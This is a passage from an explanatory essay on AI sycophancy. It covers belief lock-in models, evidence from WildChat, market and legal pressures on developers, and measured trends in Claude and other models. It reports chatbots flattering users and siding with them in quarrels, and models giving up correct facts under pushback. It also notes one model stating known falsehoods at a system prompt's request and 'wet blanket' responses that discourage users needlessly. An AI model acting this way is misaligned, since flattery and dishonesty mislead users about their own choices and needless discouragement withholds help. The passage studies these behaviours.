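In another task, people estimated what share of moving dots was going to the right. An accurate algorithm improved their independent judgments, and a biased one made them more biased. Participants thought the accurate algorithm had influenced them more, although the two effects were equally large. A developer who asked users how much a model had swayed them would therefore get a misleading answer.

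In the experiment with faces, Glickman and Sharot trained a network on people's answers and showed its verdicts to other people, but they did not train a second network on the newly biased answers. Their network also wasn't sycophantic, since it gave the same verdict whatever the participant had said. The result shows how a machine can spread a slight shared error, but not that a chatbot which agrees with everyone would do the same.

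*The Lock-in Hypothesis* (Qiu, He and colleagues, 2025) models the complete cycle mathematically. Many people try to estimate an unknown number. Each person makes noisy measurements and consults the same AI, which learns from everyone's current beliefs and reports a combined estimate. People treat this estimate as independent evidence, although it already contains their own opinions, so they count the same evidence twice. The AI then learns from their inflated confidence.

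Let N − 1 be the number of people, λ₁ the weight that the AI gives to each person's belief, and λ₂ the weight that each person gives to the AI. The group almost surely settles on a false answer if

(N − 1) × λ₁ × λ₂ > 1

and on the true one otherwise. The left-hand side plays the same role as g, the fraction of a push that comes back after one full round. Suppose there are 100 people and both weights are 0.2. One person's measurement reaches the AI with a weight of 0.2 and returns to each of the 100 people with a weight of 0.04. Across the group it now counts as 4 measurements, and after another round as 16. These echoes soon outweigh anything new that people observe. With weights of 0.05, a measurement comes back as only 0.25, and the echoes die away.

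Whether the threshold is easy to cross with many users depends on how the AI combines their beliefs. If it averages them instead of adding up their confidence, each person's weight is 1 / (N − 1) and the condition becomes λ₂ > 1, which means people would have to trust the AI more than themselves. Qiu and colleagues also note that people tend to give each opinion less weight as a group grows, and that fact-checking and sources of knowledge outside the group work against lock-in.

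The researchers also ran simulations in which 100 copies of a small language model repeatedly consulted an "authority" that had read all their opinions. On each of four topics, the copies moved towards one extreme view. But they received no new evidence, and the researchers had told them how much to trust the authority.

Qiu and colleagues looked for the effect in 837,989 real conversations from WildChat, a dataset collected over about a year from a site that gave access to ChatGPT models. They measured the diversity of ideas about morality, politics and religion in users' messages. Over time, diversity fell among people using GPT-4 but rose among those using GPT-3.5-turbo. The trend turned downwards at each of three dates when the site switched to a newer version of a model.

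Among the most active users, all six of the researchers' measures also pointed to a loss of diversity after new versions arrived, but only two of the results were significant. Qiu and colleagues call this evidence preliminary and don't know why the drops occurred. A new version might attract different tasks or encourage people to write differently. What people write about is also only a rough guide to what they believe, and a poor guide to how certain they are.

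Even strong evidence of lock-in would not confirm the sycophancy loop. In Qiu and colleagues' model of lock-in, everyone ends up with the same belief, whereas a sycophantic chatbot supports opposite beliefs in different people, as when it tells both Lena and her brother that they were right. Both could happen at once if a chatbot agrees with users who state a view and gives everyone else the most popular view.

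### Pressures for and against agreement

Demand is the simplest reason to expect ever more agreeable models. In the experiments described earlier, 54.6 per cent of people chose to continue with a sycophantic AI, and people rated an objective persona lower than an ordinary chatbot. GPT-4o remained popular even after its worst update. When OpenAI replaced it with GPT-5 in August 2025, many users protested, and the company soon restored it for paying subscribers. The protesters may have missed its warmth, writing style or familiarity, so their protests show attachment to the model but not necessarily a wish for undeserved agreement. OpenAI nevertheless retired GPT-4o from ChatGPT in February 2026.

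A company that earns money from subscriptions has to take such preferences seriously, but it also has to protect its reputation. The April 2025 update did well with users in the trial but lasted only a few days in public. Flattery that is pleasant in a handful of replies may become embarrassing once hundreds of millions of people are getting it. However, concern for reputation only discourages sycophancy that people notice. It gives a developer a strong reason to remove gushing praise and less reason to remove one-sided selection of facts, although the experiments on belief suggest that the selection does more to make people certain.

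Customers who need correct work also put pressure on AI companies to reduce sycophancy. Software development made up about 40 per cent of the Claude conversations that Sharma and colleagues sampled, and fewer than 1 per cent of those carried a moderate or severe risk of disempowerment. When a chatbot confirms a programmer's mistake, the program doesn't work, as happened to the students in the experiment by Bo and colleagues. But this pressure may not help Lena, because a model can correct mistakes in code and still side with users in their quarrels, and a business that buys it for the code has little reason to complain.

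Developers also face legal risks. Eight US state attorneys general sued OpenAI in October 2026, as Tech Policy Press reported in *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI*. They allege that the company presented ChatGPT as safe, especially for children, when it was not, and that the chatbot encouraged delusions. OpenAI says it has built strong protections for young users. Such cases could make the worst forms of sycophancy very expensive. They are much less likely to affect everyday validation, because someone who falls out with a brother after taking a chatbot's advice will seldom have a case to bring, or even know that the advice was bad.

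Some developers already train against users' apparent preferences. Anthropic studied how people push back when Claude gives relationship advice they dislike, and wrote artificial scenarios with the same patterns. Claude produced two replies to each scenario, and another copy of Claude graded them against the company's written principles. In this kind of training, what users learn to like matters less than the company's principles. Training therefore doesn't have to reinforce users' existing preferences, but this depends on a company continuing to choose principles over approval.

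### Whether sycophancy is rising or falling

Recent measurements of sycophancy vary, partly because they cover different behaviour. Anthropic's study of personal guidance examined about 38,000 conversations from March and April 2026 in which people asked Claude what they should do. An automated grader found sycophancy in 9 per cent of them, but in 25 per cent of those about relationships and 38 per cent of those about spirituality. Conversations about relationships made up 12 per cent of the total, so they accounted for about a third of the sycophantic ones.

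Claude's rate of sycophancy was 18 per cent when users pushed back and 9 per cent when they didn't. This fits the first link of the conversation loop. But users pushed back most often about relationships, where Claude was more sycophantic anyway, so the topic may explain some of the difference.

Anthropic compared newer models by giving them real conversations in which older versions had been sycophantic. The newer models continued these conversations as if the earlier replies were their own. Claude Opus 4.7 was sycophantic half as often as Opus 4.6 on relationship advice, and it also improved in the other areas of personal guidance. Anthropic cautions that it can't say how much the new training data contributed, because much else changes between models.

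In June 2026, Anthropic reported in its system card for Claude Sonnet 5 that sycophancy had "markedly improved" since Sonnet 4.6. According to the September card for Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, however, Mythos 5.1 was less honest under pressure than other recent Claude models. When it judged the harm to be low, it more often followed a system prompt's instruction to state something it knew to be false. This is deference to whoever sets up the chatbot rather than to the user's beliefs, but it shows that a developer can reduce one kind of compliance while another grows.

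Research from outside the companies is less encouraging. *ИИ-модели больше не выдумывают ссылки, но льстят всё больше*, a Russian news article by Vladimir Gubailovsky from November 2026, describes a Stanford study of how the known weaknesses of language models change over time. Nearly half of these weaknesses disappeared, on average 16 months after researchers first described them, and the newest models hardly ever invented references. But three weaknesses had grown, including the tendency to agree with the user.

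Two other studies tested how easily models give up a correct answer. UNESCO and University College London found that users could quickly persuade popular models to abandon established facts about the climate, according to BusinessGreen's *'Sycophantic by design'* (2026). TWiT.tv's *Will AI Tell You When You're Wrong?* (2026) describes a study by the University of Cincinnati and Texas A&M in which models at first resisted absurd claims, such as that the Earth is flat, but could give in after several rounds of objections. The University of Cincinnati said AI companies had made substantial changes since that study.

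| Behaviour | Models compared | Change |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Sycophancy in relationship advice | Claude Opus 4.7 with Opus 4.6 | Half the rate |
| Sycophancy in the company's alignment assessment | Claude Sonnet 5 with Sonnet 4.6 | Marked improvement |
| Honesty when a system prompt asks for a false claim | Claude Mythos 5.1 with recent Claude models | Worse |
| Agreement with the user, among known weaknesses | Newer with older language models | Worse |
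| Giving up facts when users object | Several popular models | Still common, with no trend reported |

One company measured these improvements in its own models, partly with a test built around a problem it had just trained them to avoid. *DelusionEval* gives some outside support, since GPT-5.4 gave far fewer sycophantic replies than GPT-4o when both continued the same troubled conversations. It seems that developers can lower sycophancy in the situations they measure, but that agreement under repeated pressure remains a common fault. No test has followed all the leading models over several years on both factual errors and personal advice, so nobody can give one overall trend.

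Such a test would also have to count undeserved criticism. Otherwise, a chatbot that told Lena she was wrong regardless of what had happened would get a perfect score. Anthropic qualified its positive report on Sonnet 5 with a remark about "wet blanket" responses, a name that suggests needless discouragement.
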